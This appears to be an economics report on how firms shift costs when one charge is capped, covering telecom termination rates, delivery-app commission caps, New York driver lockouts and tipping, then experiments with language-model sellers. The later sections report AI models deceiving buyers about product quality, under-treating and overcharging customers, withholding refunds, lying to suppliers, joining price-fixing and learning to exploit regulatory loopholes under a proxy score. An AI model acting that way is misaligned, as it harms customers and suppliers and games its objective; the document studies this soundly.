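Genakos and Valletti attribute the difference to the growth of calls between mobiles. In Britain, people spent 15.7 billion minutes on calls from landlines to mobiles in 2005 and about the same amount on calls between different mobile networks. By 2012, calls from landlines to mobiles had fallen to 9.4 billion minutes, while calls between mobile networks had risen to 43 billion. Genakos and Valletti grouped countries by the share of calls that came from mobiles when regulation began, and found a waterbed effect only where that share had been low.

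A one-penny cut in the British termination rate would have cost mobile operators £157 million a year in payments from landline companies in 2005, but only £94 million in 2012. It would also have reduced payments between mobile operators by £430 million in 2012, but those payments stay within the industry. Lower rates between mobile networks can also strengthen competition by making it cheaper for a small operator's customers to call people on larger networks. The later study found no clear effect of regulation on profits, although operators may have been cutting other costs at the same time.

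## Delivery and ride-hailing apps under commission caps and pay rules

Delivery apps, like mobile operators, charge two parties for one transaction. An American restaurant typically pays the app a commission of about 30% of the order, and the customer pays delivery and service fees on top. If a $30 order carries $4 of customer fees, the app takes in $13 and must pay the courier from that.

Software already controls most of what an app company might change when a law limits one of these charges, including customer fees, the order in which restaurants appear, how far couriers travel and which drivers can log in. The company can adjust any of these in one city without changing it elsewhere. In most documented cases, though, managers decided what to adjust, and some explained why. There is much less evidence of algorithms making such changes automatically.

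### New fees for customers

San Francisco became the first American city to cap restaurant commissions, at 15%, on 13 April 2020. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments, with about 60 million residents, had a cap (Sullivan 2025, *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*). Most chose 15%, which costs the app $4.50 on a $30 order. Sullivan estimates that DoorDash, the largest American delivery app, normally makes about $3.45 on an order after paying the courier. DoorDash would therefore have lost money on many orders if it had changed nothing else.

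Chicago's cap covered delivery fees, service fees and any other cost to the restaurant (City of Chicago, 2020), so an app could not avoid it by renaming part of the commission. But the city did not limit customer fees, and DoorDash added a "Chicago Fee" of $1.50 to every order there. On a $30 order, that recovered a third of the $4.50 DoorDash lost to the cap. Sullivan puts the fee at $2.50, so DoorDash may have raised it later, which would have increased the share recovered to 56%.

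PYMNTS reported that by March 2021 DoorDash had added a "Regulatory Response Fee" of $1 to $2.50 in 57 of at least 68 places with commission caps. Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, wrote that delivery companies had long warned they would pass the cost of caps on to customers, but that flat charges of $1.50 or $2 would probably not make up the whole loss. Scott Weiner, a Chicago restaurateur, told the magazine that DoorDash was charging the fee "to make a point" and blame the city.

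The City of Chicago (2021) sued DoorDash, arguing among other things that the fee's name misled customers into thinking the city required it. DoorDash settled the case for $18 million in November 2025 and says it has stopped the practices (Axios, *DoorDash settles lawsuit with Chicago for $18 million*, 2025).

Sullivan measured the wider effect by comparing postcodes with and without caps from January 2020 to June 2021. The caps raised customer fees by about 28% at DoorDash and 7% at Uber Eats. Apps had been collecting $4 to $5 an order from customers, so DoorDash's increase was worth roughly $1.10 to $1.40. That is between a quarter and a third of the commission it lost on a $30 order, so the waterbed effect was far from complete.

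### Delivery range and promotion

An app can also give a restaurant less service for a lower commission. DoorDash introduced three plans, at 15%, 25% and 30%, and the more expensive plans gave restaurants a wider delivery area and more marketing, according to Cheddar's *DoorDash Offers Standard Commissions Amid Nationwide Pushback to Delivery Fees*. Range matters because halving the delivery radius removes three quarters of the area. DoorDash's chief revenue officer presented the plans as a choice for restaurants with different needs. The plans show that the company already charged more for range and promotion, but they don't show that it cut either in response to caps, because they weren't limited to places with caps.

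In 2023, critics accused DoorDash of using its commission plans to get around Philadelphia's 15% cap on food-delivery fees. The company had rolled back many restaurants' plans, which may have left some paying more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DoorDash is accused of ‘thwarting’ Philadelphia’s cap on food-delivery fees* (2023).

The best-known evidence on promotion comes from the first months of the caps. *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Wang, 2024) compared restaurants in 14 places that introduced caps between April and July 2020 with similar restaurants in places that introduced them later. Li and Wang treated each phone that stayed in a restaurant for less than 20 minutes, whether a customer's or a courier's, as a takeaway order, and used card payments to estimate sales.

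Independent restaurants on the apps, which the caps were meant to help, lost 2.5% of their takeaway orders and 3.9% of their sales after commission. Chain restaurants gained 4.5% on both measures. Independents kept more of what they sold through the apps, and their revenue after commission from those sales rose by 4.2%. But their direct takeaway sales fell by 2.9%, which Li and Wang attribute to fewer people finding them on the apps.

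Researchers downloaded one large platform's page for each city every week. After a city capped commissions, independent restaurants' share of the listings on its page fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the share from cities without caps rose by 3.5 points. The average delivery fee rose by $0.42 and the expected wait by about a minute. About a fifth of the fee increase came from the platform listing restaurants that were farther away.

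These pages show what the platform recommended, but not how it chose. Its managers may have told engineers to favour chains, or the cap may have changed the rankings without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the software ranks restaurants by the commission it expects from showing each one. Of the customers who see an independent restaurant, 10% order from it, compared with 8% for a chain, and each order is worth $30. At a 30% commission, the independent is worth 90 cents per view and the chain 72 cents, so the independent comes first. Capping the independent's commission at 15% cuts its value to 45 cents, and the same formula puts the chain first. Chains may also have bought more promotion, which would make the pages look much the same.

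The chains' advantage also depends on the caps having exempted them. Li and Wang say the 14 caps they studied covered only independent restaurants, but Sullivan finds that just 19% of the caps introduced before 2022 excluded chains. If some of the 14 also covered chains, those caps gave platforms no reason to favor chains, and something else must explain part of the result.

Li and Wang calculate that the platforms' total commission fell by 17.9%, and that it would have fallen by 30% if the platforms had not responded. This implies that they recovered about 40% of the commission they would otherwise have lost, but promoting chains can account for very little of that. Commission from chains rose by 2.3%, and chains made up about 40% of sales, so the increase was worth less than 1% of all commission.

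Most of the apparent recovery comes from the independents. Halving their rate should have halved the commission they paid, and recommending them less would have reduced it further, but it fell by only 26.4%. Many of them may have been paying less than 30% before the cap. Some platforms may also have kept charging more than the cap, as Chicago later accused Grubhub of doing.

### Who gained and who lost

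Sullivan's results for later months are more favorable to restaurants. Orders through the apps fell by about 6% under caps, but orders placed directly with restaurants rose by about 4.5% as customers avoided the higher fees. Restaurants pay no commission on direct orders. The rise in direct orders conflicts with Li and Wang's finding that independents' own takeaway sales fell. The two studies cover different periods and restaurants, and Sullivan's direct orders include meals eaten on the premises, which had largely stopped in the months Li and Wang studied.

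Sullivan also built a model of the industry in which platforms set their fees, restaurants decide which platforms to join and what to charge, and customers then choose where to order. The table shows the effect of cutting commissions from 30% to 15%, in dollars per order placed before the cut. Each row adds one more response to the cut.

| Responses included | Restaurants | Customers |
|---|---|---|
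| Lower commission only | +4.04 | – |
| Platforms raise customer fees | +2.89 | −3.00 |
| More restaurants join platforms | +2.28 | −2.39 |
| Restaurants change their prices | +0.92 | −0.46 |

Restaurants lose 77% of what the cap gives them through competition with one another. Joining a platform costs them money, and many of the orders they gain there would otherwise have gone to other restaurants. They also cut their menu prices on the apps. A meal on DoorDash costs about 21% more than the same meal ordered directly under a 30% commission, but only 9% more under a 15% commission. Customers get this saving on menu prices while paying the new fee.

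Under stricter commission caps, the platforms lose more than restaurants and customers together gain, so total welfare falls. Milder caps of 23% to 30% raise it by at most 6 cents an order. Sullivan estimates a much larger gain, $1.81 an order, from freezing customer fees and cutting commissions to 18%, where the platforms just break even. Most of that gain goes to customers. Restaurants often end up worse off because people who would have ordered directly use the apps instead.

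The simulated fee increases are larger than the actual ones. Fees would have to rise by at least $3.00 an order for customers to lose that much from higher fees alone, but DoorDash's measured increase was less than half that. Platforms may have raised fees less because most caps were temporary. If so, restaurants did better in 2020 and 2021 than in the model, and customers may not have lost anything.

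The results have also changed between versions of the paper. Sullivan (2024), in *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, found that customers suffered most from a 15% cap. Li and Wang describe a change in recommendations that would hurt independents and help chains, but neither version allows for it.

### The cities' case and the rules in New York

City governments wanted to help restaurants through a wave of closures when commissions could reach 30%. A small restaurant has little power to negotiate with a large app, and if it stays off the apps, it loses orders to competitors. Estimates in an earlier version of Sullivan's paper support restaurants' complaints about the apps. If the platforms disappeared, restaurants' profits would rise by about $29 a year per resident, though customers would lose about $48.

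A city council may also care more about its own restaurants and residents than about a delivery company's shareholders. In Sullivan's table, restaurants gain 92 cents and customers lose 46 cents, so the two groups together gain 46 cents.

New York City made its cap permanent in August 2021, limiting charges to 15% for delivery and 5% for advertising and other services. DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats sued, arguing that the cap violated their right to make contracts and forced them to operate at a loss, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The case settled in June 2025, and the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 79* (2025) created exemptions from the limits.

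The City of New York (2026) now lists separate maximums of 15% for delivery, 5% for basic services such as listing a restaurant and processing its orders, 20% for enhanced services and, with some exceptions, 3% for card payments. An app may sell enhanced services only if it also offers the basic ones for 5% or less. A restaurant that buys both delivery and enhanced services at the maximum pays 35% before card charges, more than the 30% fees that led to the cap.

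A restaurant can refuse the enhanced services and keep the cheaper package, but it may lose orders if its neighbours accept and move above it in the app's listings. The law also lets restaurants charge higher prices on the apps, according to Restaurant Business. "Lifting the cap isn't our first choice", said Andrew Rigie, who heads a New York restaurant association. The city still enforces the limits, and in April 2026 it announced a settlement that requires the app HungryPanda to certify each year that it complies.

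### How New York's pay formula rewarded lockouts

New York City also sets minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. The basic rates apply to each mile and minute with a passenger, but drivers spend much of a shift waiting for a request or driving to a pickup. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission therefore divides the pay for each trip by the utilization rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with passengers. In an example from its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers have a passenger half the time, so a trip worth $20 at the basic rates pays $40.

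Suppose drivers spend 5,800 hours with passengers, and the basic rates come to $30 for each of those hours. Suppose the companies then lock idle drivers out of the app for 1,000 hours without losing any trips.

| | No lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a passenger | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Hours logged in | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Utilization rate | 52.7% | 58% |
| Pay for a $20 trip | $37.93 | $34.48 |
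| Total pay | $330,000 | $300,000 |

Total pay is $30 times the hours logged in, so the companies save $30 for each idle hour they remove, while passengers take the same rides. A driver locked out mid-shift gets nothing for that hour, although she may still be sitting in a rented car in Manhattan.

The saving is delayed because the city reviews the rate only once a year. At the start of 2024, the formula used an industry-wide utilization rate of 58%. Drivers' utilization between May 2023 and April 2024 was 53.3%, so the companies faced a higher pay rate at the next review unless they could raise average utilization.

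The city meant its pay formula to discourage the companies from signing up more drivers than they could keep busy. According to the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the companies kept signing up drivers for years and then restricted existing drivers' access to the apps. A hiring freeze would also have raised utilization, but it would have left existing drivers with more trips instead of taking away hours they had counted on.

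### The lockouts of 2024 and the city's reply

In May 2024, Uber began locking New York City drivers out of its app during quiet periods, and Lyft threatened to follow. Some drivers said their earnings fell by as much as half, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). The companies said they wanted to limit the idle time they had to pay for. An Uber spokesperson later said, "We agree that lockouts are horrible", in an investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But both companies argued that the pay rule made lockouts necessary.

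Executives therefore chose the policy, and the app carried it out. Much less is known about how the software selected drivers to block, and when. Bloomberg's evidence came from reports by more than 800 drivers and interviews with 118 of them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. This evidence refuted the companies' claim that lockouts were rare, but drivers cannot see the rule that locked them out.

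The city first negotiated with Uber and Lyft, and on 31 July 2024 it dropped a threat of new pay rules after both companies agreed to scale back the lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, called the deal "phony", amNewYork reported. It said Uber would stop only if Lyft locked out more drivers to raise its own utilization. In October the city comptroller, Brad Lander, called for rules to end lockouts. By then the companies stood to save tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions, in future driver pay, Lung (2024) reported.

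In January 2025 the commission proposed replacing the 58% rate with 53.3%, calculated from the last twelve months without lockouts. On a trip worth $20 at the basic rates, this change alone would raise pay from $34.48 to $37.52. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025), the proposal also required companies to give 72 hours' notice before restricting drivers' access. With notice, drivers can plan to work elsewhere or return a rented car.

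Using data from before the 2024 lockouts stops the companies from profiting from them. It would not prevent new lockouts before a later review, so the city also needed to limit lockouts directly. On 25 June 2025 the commission adopted new limits and raised minimum pay by about 5%, less than the 6.1% it first proposed, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2025). A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles would pay the driver at least $29.07.

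A further change to the pay rule took effect in September. In a comment included in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), one driver complained that the change cut the per-mile rate by 12% and raised the per-minute rate by 10%. If those figures are right, a slow trip across Manhattan now pays more, while a fast trip to the airport may pay less.

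Lyft still says New York's driver pay formula forces it to limit when drivers can work. According to City Limits, Lyft now has a waiting list for new drivers in the city, and Uber says it has stopped taking them on. From the start, the city wanted the companies to limit new drivers, though this shuts out people who want to begin driving.

### Tipping after checkout

New York began enforcing a minimum wage for food delivery workers on 4 December 2023. The rate is now $21.44 an hour. The apps raised customers' fees to pay for it. Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved the tip option from the checkout page to a separate step after the order. They did this to make the cost at checkout seem lower, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026).

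The average tip on Uber Eats and DoorDash fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. It has since fallen to $0.76. Customers on apps that still ask at checkout tip an average of $2.17.

When customers tip less, the app can raise its fees without raising the total they pay. Suppose a customer pays $4 in fees and a $3.66 tip. If the app adds $2.73 to its fees and the tip falls to $0.93, the customer still pays $7.66 in total. The app can put the extra $2.73 towards the minimum wage, but the worker loses the same amount in tips.

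The city estimates that workers on the two apps lost $554 million in tips by June 2025. Total pay to delivery workers rose by $1.2 billion. If that figure leaves out tips, the lost tips offset a little under half of the gain. The minimum wage did not shrink the industry, since weekly deliveries rose from 2.6 million to 3.3 million.

DoorDash called the city's report "flat out wrong", according to Bloomberg's *DoorDash, Uber drivers stiffed out of $550M in tips, NYC says*. Customers' knowledge that workers earned more is unlikely to explain the drop in tips, because it happened within a single week on only two apps, while tips held steady on rival apps whose workers were entitled to the same minimum. The exact loss is less certain, because it depends on how much customers would have kept tipping as fees rose.

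Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Stolen $550M From Workers By Changing How Customers Tip* (2026) reports that the companies moved the tipping prompt only in New York, on the day the pay rule took effect. This timing suggests a deliberate design decision. A pricing algorithm could have raised the fees, but the available evidence doesn't show that one moved the prompt.

The city responded with a law, due to take effect on 26 January 2026, that requires the apps to let customers tip during checkout, with a 10% option and a space to enter another amount. The city expects this to raise workers' earnings by $390 million a year if the two apps offer New Yorkers the same tipping options they offer elsewhere. Uber and DoorDash sued to block the law, and the court had not ruled when the city published its figures that month.

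## Language-model sellers when prices or fees are limited

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also set a business's prices, and researchers have started to test them as sellers. In most of these tests, the model chooses only a price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had models compete with one another and with older pricing algorithms. All the sellers offered identical goods, and the cheapest seller got every customer. Some models kept prices well above cost, depending on how the researchers had connected them to the market. Because the sellers could change only their prices, the experiment could not show whether they would change fees, quality, pack size or availability when prices are capped.

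Businesses may give their agents more freedom than that. According to Bichler and colleagues, software vendors already offer designs for agents that connect to a merchant's catalogue, stock, prices and advertising campaigns, then prepare changes for a person to approve.

A few experiments leave the seller something else to change. In one, a platform fixes the price and the seller chooses the quality. In others, a rule forbids one kind of cheating but not another, or customers learn to avoid a fee. None tests a legal price cap on an agent that sets prices for a real company.

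### Fixed prices and hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace in which sellers cannot set prices. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all language models, trade for ten rounds. The platform sets the price at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make, and a low-quality one costs $2. Sellers choose both the quality they make and the quality they advertise, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying.

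| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high quality, and the buyer claims on a guarantee | −$2 | $3 |

Buyers rated their purchases publicly, but bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did. Each seller could spend $18 a round on production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. The nine earn $54 if the seller passes them off as high quality, while the four earn $16, so a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale.

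The models cheated much less than that. In an average run, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were deceptive. The sellers may have been honest, or they may have missed the profitable strategies. Together they earned $1,234 a run. Ten sellers who honestly made four good products every round would have earned $1,600, and ten who cheated every time could have earned more than $4,000 before the buyers' money ran out. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, an old model that OpenAI released in 2024. A current model would probably find the profitable strategies more often.

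The 13% figure is also unstable. Lei and colleagues elsewhere report about 132 falsely advertised products per run for the same kind of market, or 26% of all products listed.

The researchers conclude that the models exploited the market's weaknesses without explicit instruction. However, the instructions made profit the sellers' sole objective and told them they could advertise any quality, regardless of what they had made. The experiment therefore measures how often models use a deception they are permitted to use, and is weaker evidence of whether they would think of one themselves. In separate interviews, every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, but the question offered only two answers, and the one in favour of switching mentioned maximising profit.

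In a second version of the market, sellers could guarantee a claim of high quality by staking $8. A buyer who then received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a seller who cheats earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars. When *p* exceeds one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns.

Deceptive sales fell from about 46 a run to 14, which was 3% of the total. Honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365, and buyers' gains rose from $776 to $1,485. Sellers' earnings also rose, to $1,625.

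That $1,625 is exactly what the sellers would have earned if every deceptive sale had brought in the full $6. If the total counts lost stakes, no seller lost one, so the remaining cheats either offered no guarantee or sold to buyers who did not challenge them. Buyers bought everything, with or without a guarantee, so a shrewder seller would have cheated without offering one, which is the nearest unblocked strategy in this market. The guarantee might therefore work less well on a more capable model, unless buyers refused to pay $8 for products without one.

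Lei and colleagues also posted bad news on the sellers' message board. The guarantee reduced deceptive sales from 7.4 a run to none when the news was a rise in platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1 when it was a large loan payment due in a week. When the news was that competitors had cut their prices by 18% to 25%, deceptive sales were 9.8 a run without the guarantee and 8.0 with it, a difference that could easily be chance with only five runs of each version. This was also an odd form of pressure, because no seller in this market could cut prices.

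Every version of the market in the experiment fixes the price, so none shows how the models behave when they can set prices freely. The experiment shows that models at least sometimes skimp on hidden quality when they cannot change the price, but it can't show that the fixed price causes this.

### Repairs the customer cannot judge

A mechanic can do a minor repair on a car that needs a major one, or bill for a major repair after doing a minor one. Even afterwards, the customer usually cannot tell which repair the car needed. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for them using OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

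Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the experts know which. A minor repair costs the expert 2 and fixes only minor problems, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes either kind. A customer gains 10 if the problem is fixed and nothing if it isn't, and pays either way. A customer who doesn't visit an expert gets 1.6. Each expert posts one price for a minor repair and another for a major one.

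Erlei and Meub tested two rules, each of which forbids one way of cheating. The first requires the bill to match the repair the expert did. This prevents overcharging, but the expert can still under-treat the customer by doing too small a repair. The second requires the expert to fix the problem, which prevents under-treatment but allows overcharging.

Suppose an expert charges 4 for a minor repair that costs 2, and 7 for a major repair that costs 6. When a customer has a major problem, the expert earns 1 by doing the major repair, or 5 by doing the minor one and billing for the major one. If the bill must match the work, the expert can no longer earn 5, but would still earn 2 by doing the minor repair and billing for it. To remove the incentive to do the wrong repair, the expert would have to earn the same margin on both, for example by charging 3 and 7. Customers who understood this would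 prefer experts with equal margins.

The researchers also varied the goal they gave the experts. The table shows the results over 16 rounds in which customers could not recognise an expert they had used before, alongside the results of an earlier experiment with people.

| Experts' objective | Under-treatment, no rule | Overcharging, no rule | Under-treatment, bill must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73% | 79% | 53% |
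| None stated | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Fairness towards the customer | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Total payoff of both | 6% | 7% | 3% |

When the bill had to match the work, human experts also became more likely to do the right repair. Models given a selfish objective or no objective still under-treated almost every customer with a major problem. They had done the same without the rule, so under-treatment had almost no room to increase. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ban on overcharging pushes experts towards more under-treatment.

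Under the rule, the average price paid to experts with no stated objective fell from 4.7 to 2.7, and each expert's profit fell from 2.0 to 0.7 a round. They could have tried to recover the loss by charging more for minor repairs, but the language-model customers mostly chose the cheapest expert, and experts who had any customers averaged about three of the four. Credit card customers, too, would have easily noticed a higher interest rate, and issuers recovered little or nothing by raising rates.

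Choosing by price alone also left the customers exposed to fraud. They did not check which repair earned an expert more, so experts gained nothing from setting equal margins. When customers could recognise experts they had used before, under-treatment by experts with no stated objective fell only to 87% without the rule and stayed at 99% with it.

Erlei and Meub also found that total income in these markets was lower with the rule than without it. The rule probably did not cause the difference, because if every expert does minor repairs with or without it, total income depends only on how many customers come and how many of them happen to have minor problems.

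The rule that experts must fix the problem was tested only in markets lasting a single round. Without the rule, hardly any customers came unless the experts were trying to maximise the total payoff. With it, every customer came. Experts with a selfish objective or no objective still overcharged whenever they could, and their average price was 8 for either type of repair. Without the rule, they had asked about 5 for a minor repair and 7 or 8 for a major one. Part of the increase covers higher costs, because fixing every problem costs an expert 4 on average, while doing only minor repairs costs 2. Customers were still better off than if they had stayed away, since they paid 8 for a repair worth 10.

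The objective given to the experts made far more difference than either rule. A one-sentence instruction to care only about fairness almost eliminated both kinds of fraud. Experts told to maximise the total payoff were similarly honest but charged so little that they lost about 0.8 a round. Fair experts roughly broke even without a rule. When bills had to match the work, they earned 0.85 a round, compared with 0.54 for selfish experts. But all four experts in a market had the same objective, so this does not show that a fair expert would survive against a selfish one.

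### Fees that an assistant can cancel

The car-rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* is closer to the fee cases in earlier sections. Six language-model sellers charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80 to rent out. They make up the difference with two fees. One is a refuelling charge of at most $15, which a renter can avoid only by filling the tank. The other is a preselected optional extra of at most $12, which the renter must cancel online before a deadline to avoid paying.

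Both fees have a cap, but the caps never change, so the experiment does not test their effect. It instead varies how easily renters can avoid a fee. Half of the 200 simulated renters receive an AI assistant that can cancel the extra for them but can't fill the tank. A tenth of the renters never get an assistant.

The researchers copied each market at the moment the assistants arrived. In one copy the sellers' prices and terms stayed fixed, and in another the sellers could respond. The renters and random events were the same in both. Studies of real markets have to estimate what sellers would have done without a limit, but here the researchers could run that case directly.

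When sellers' terms were fixed, the assistants cost them $4.34 in fees per rental. Sellers who could adjust their terms regained 55% of this, or about $2.40. They raised the daily rate by $4.40, which alone brought in more than they had lost, but they gave up much of that gain by cutting both fees.

The recovery share is uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.31 in either direction across all thirty markets. In the twenty markets added later, the share was only 0.33, and its margin of error included zero.

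Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond and $8.70 when they could. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from a lower bill and $3.70 came from having a car at all, because some renters without an assistant used up the day without completing a booking and had to take taxis for $120. Sellers could recover the fee savings by repricing, but they could do little to reduce the benefit of completing a booking.

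### The forecast that was wrong about other renters

Economic theory suggests that assistants might hurt people who don't have one by helping others avoid fees. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, guests who overlook the parking charge subsidize cheap rooms for guests who avoid it. If more people avoid a fee, sellers have to raise the main price, and anyone who still pays the fee pays more in total.

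To turn this into a forecast, the researchers built a second market, this one without language models. Its renters and assistants followed fixed rules based on how the models had behaved in earlier tests, and its sellers did whatever a pricing tool recommended.

| Effect of the assistants | Forecast | Result with model sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Share of lost fee revenue regained | 0.66 | 0.55 |
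| Daily saving for renters with an assistant | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Extra daily cost for renters who never get one | $3.60 | $0.40 |

The forecast got the direction of every change right but greatly overestimated the extra cost to renters without an assistant. That cost was $0.40, with a margin of error of about $0.90, so it may be zero. The model sellers raised the daily rate less than expected and gave up more of their fee income. A dropped fee is dropped for all renters, and the share of rentals on which renters without an assistant paid for the optional extra fell by 30 percentage points.

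This result depended on using many markets. The first ten alone showed an extra cost of $1.71, just large enough to count as a real effect, while the next twenty showed a small saving. The researchers had decided in advance to pool all thirty.

In the thirty markets, each seller also had a pricing tool that recommended a daily rate and both fees, but the model sellers followed its fee recommendations only about a quarter of the time. In six of the markets, the researchers then announced that the tool's recommended fees would apply automatically. The sellers still controlled the daily rate, within limits, and how they presented their terms. After the assistants arrived, the share of sellers charging no fee rose from 19% to 89%.

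The tool bases its recommendations on how many renters pay each fee, so it stops recommending a fee that too many of them avoid. With fewer fees to avoid, the saving for the assistants' users fell from $10.40 a day to $5.10 over the whole simulation. This was partly because renters without an assistant now paid less too.

Replacing the seller model had almost the same effect. When a different model played the sellers and nothing else changed, 87% charged no fee. A company that switched its pricing agent to another model might therefore change its fees a great deal without meaning to.

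Sellers could also obstruct the assistants directly by requiring renters to cancel the extra by phone, which cut the assistants' success rate from 97% to 13%. Only about one seller in eighteen used this or any other obstacle at any time. Sellers who disclosed both fees and used no obstacles could display a transparency badge, which renters valued at about $6.50.

Real sellers might find obstruction more attractive than the model sellers did, because real customers read less. The simulated renters read at least one seller's terms on 83% of days, while fewer than 1% of real online shoppers open a licence agreement. When the researchers replaced the simulated renters with simple programs that read nothing, the model sellers put obstacles in front of about half of their offers. The estimated cost to renters without an assistant rose to $5.60 a day, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out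 no effect.

### Refunds in a simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, gives models a much wider choice of actions. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine and runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Nothing limits their prices, but the score is a proxy objective that gives no credit for refunding customers when a product is bad, and each refund lowers it.

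Several models identified withholding refunds as a way to save money. According to Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of its year and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The model could also report problems to a simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

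Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that an attribute left out of the proxy will fall to its minimum, and $8.54 is close to that. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with the same goal, paid $655 in refunds over the six runs and still won. That is about $109 a run, and the best models typically finish a year with around $10,000. Withholding refunds made little difference to who won, and a model that did so treated customers badly to save roughly 1% of its final balance.

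Conduct also varied between models from the same company. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception the lab had found in earlier Claude models, though it made less money and still joined some price-fixing. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5 lied to suppliers but still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

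Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This makes the results harder to apply to real shops. A model that withholds money because it thinks nobody is hurt might pay a real customer, or mistake them for a simulated one. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into a single evaluation.

In Andon Labs' latest Vending-Bench results, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark does not deduct suppliers' or customers' losses from the final balance.

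*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with real money that Andon Labs published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. This time the rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it made no sales and so had no refunds to pay.

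## A language model trained under rules that are patched one by one

The simulated markets in the previous section had fixed rules. Real regulators often change a rule when somebody gets around it, as New York City did after the driver lockouts. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model under rules that grew stricter each time it found a loophole. Their experiment comes closest to directly testing the nearest unblocked strategy, in which a goal-directed system that loses one option moves to the most similar option still open.

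### The training loop

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of them on real regulations, such as those on airline tickets, credit cards and drug patents, but left out the amendments that regulators later made to close loopholes. For example, American drug companies could once delay a generic competitor by 30 months several times over. A 2003 amendment limited them to one delay per generic application, and the simulated version omits that limit. Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds.

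Training repeats five steps:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches to date, then writes six plans for getting a high score.
2. A second language model, the simulator, works out which actions each plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other readable plan gets between 0.5 and 2, depending on how its points rank among the six and whether they beat the best earlier score.
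4. The training software adjusts the model so that it writes more plans like the well-rewarded ones.
5. The simulator's model turns each successful loophole into a new written rule, which joins the list of patches.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. The main runs had ten rounds, or 60 plans per system. The researchers never told the model to look for loopholes, but they asked only for a high score, and respecting the purpose of a rule earned no points. The score was therefore an incomplete proxy of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse.

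### How many old loopholes the model found

In the systems based on real regulations, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the missing amendments, meaning they exploited gaps that regulators later closed. Of the loopholes the model found, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. Four other open models trained the same way matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments.

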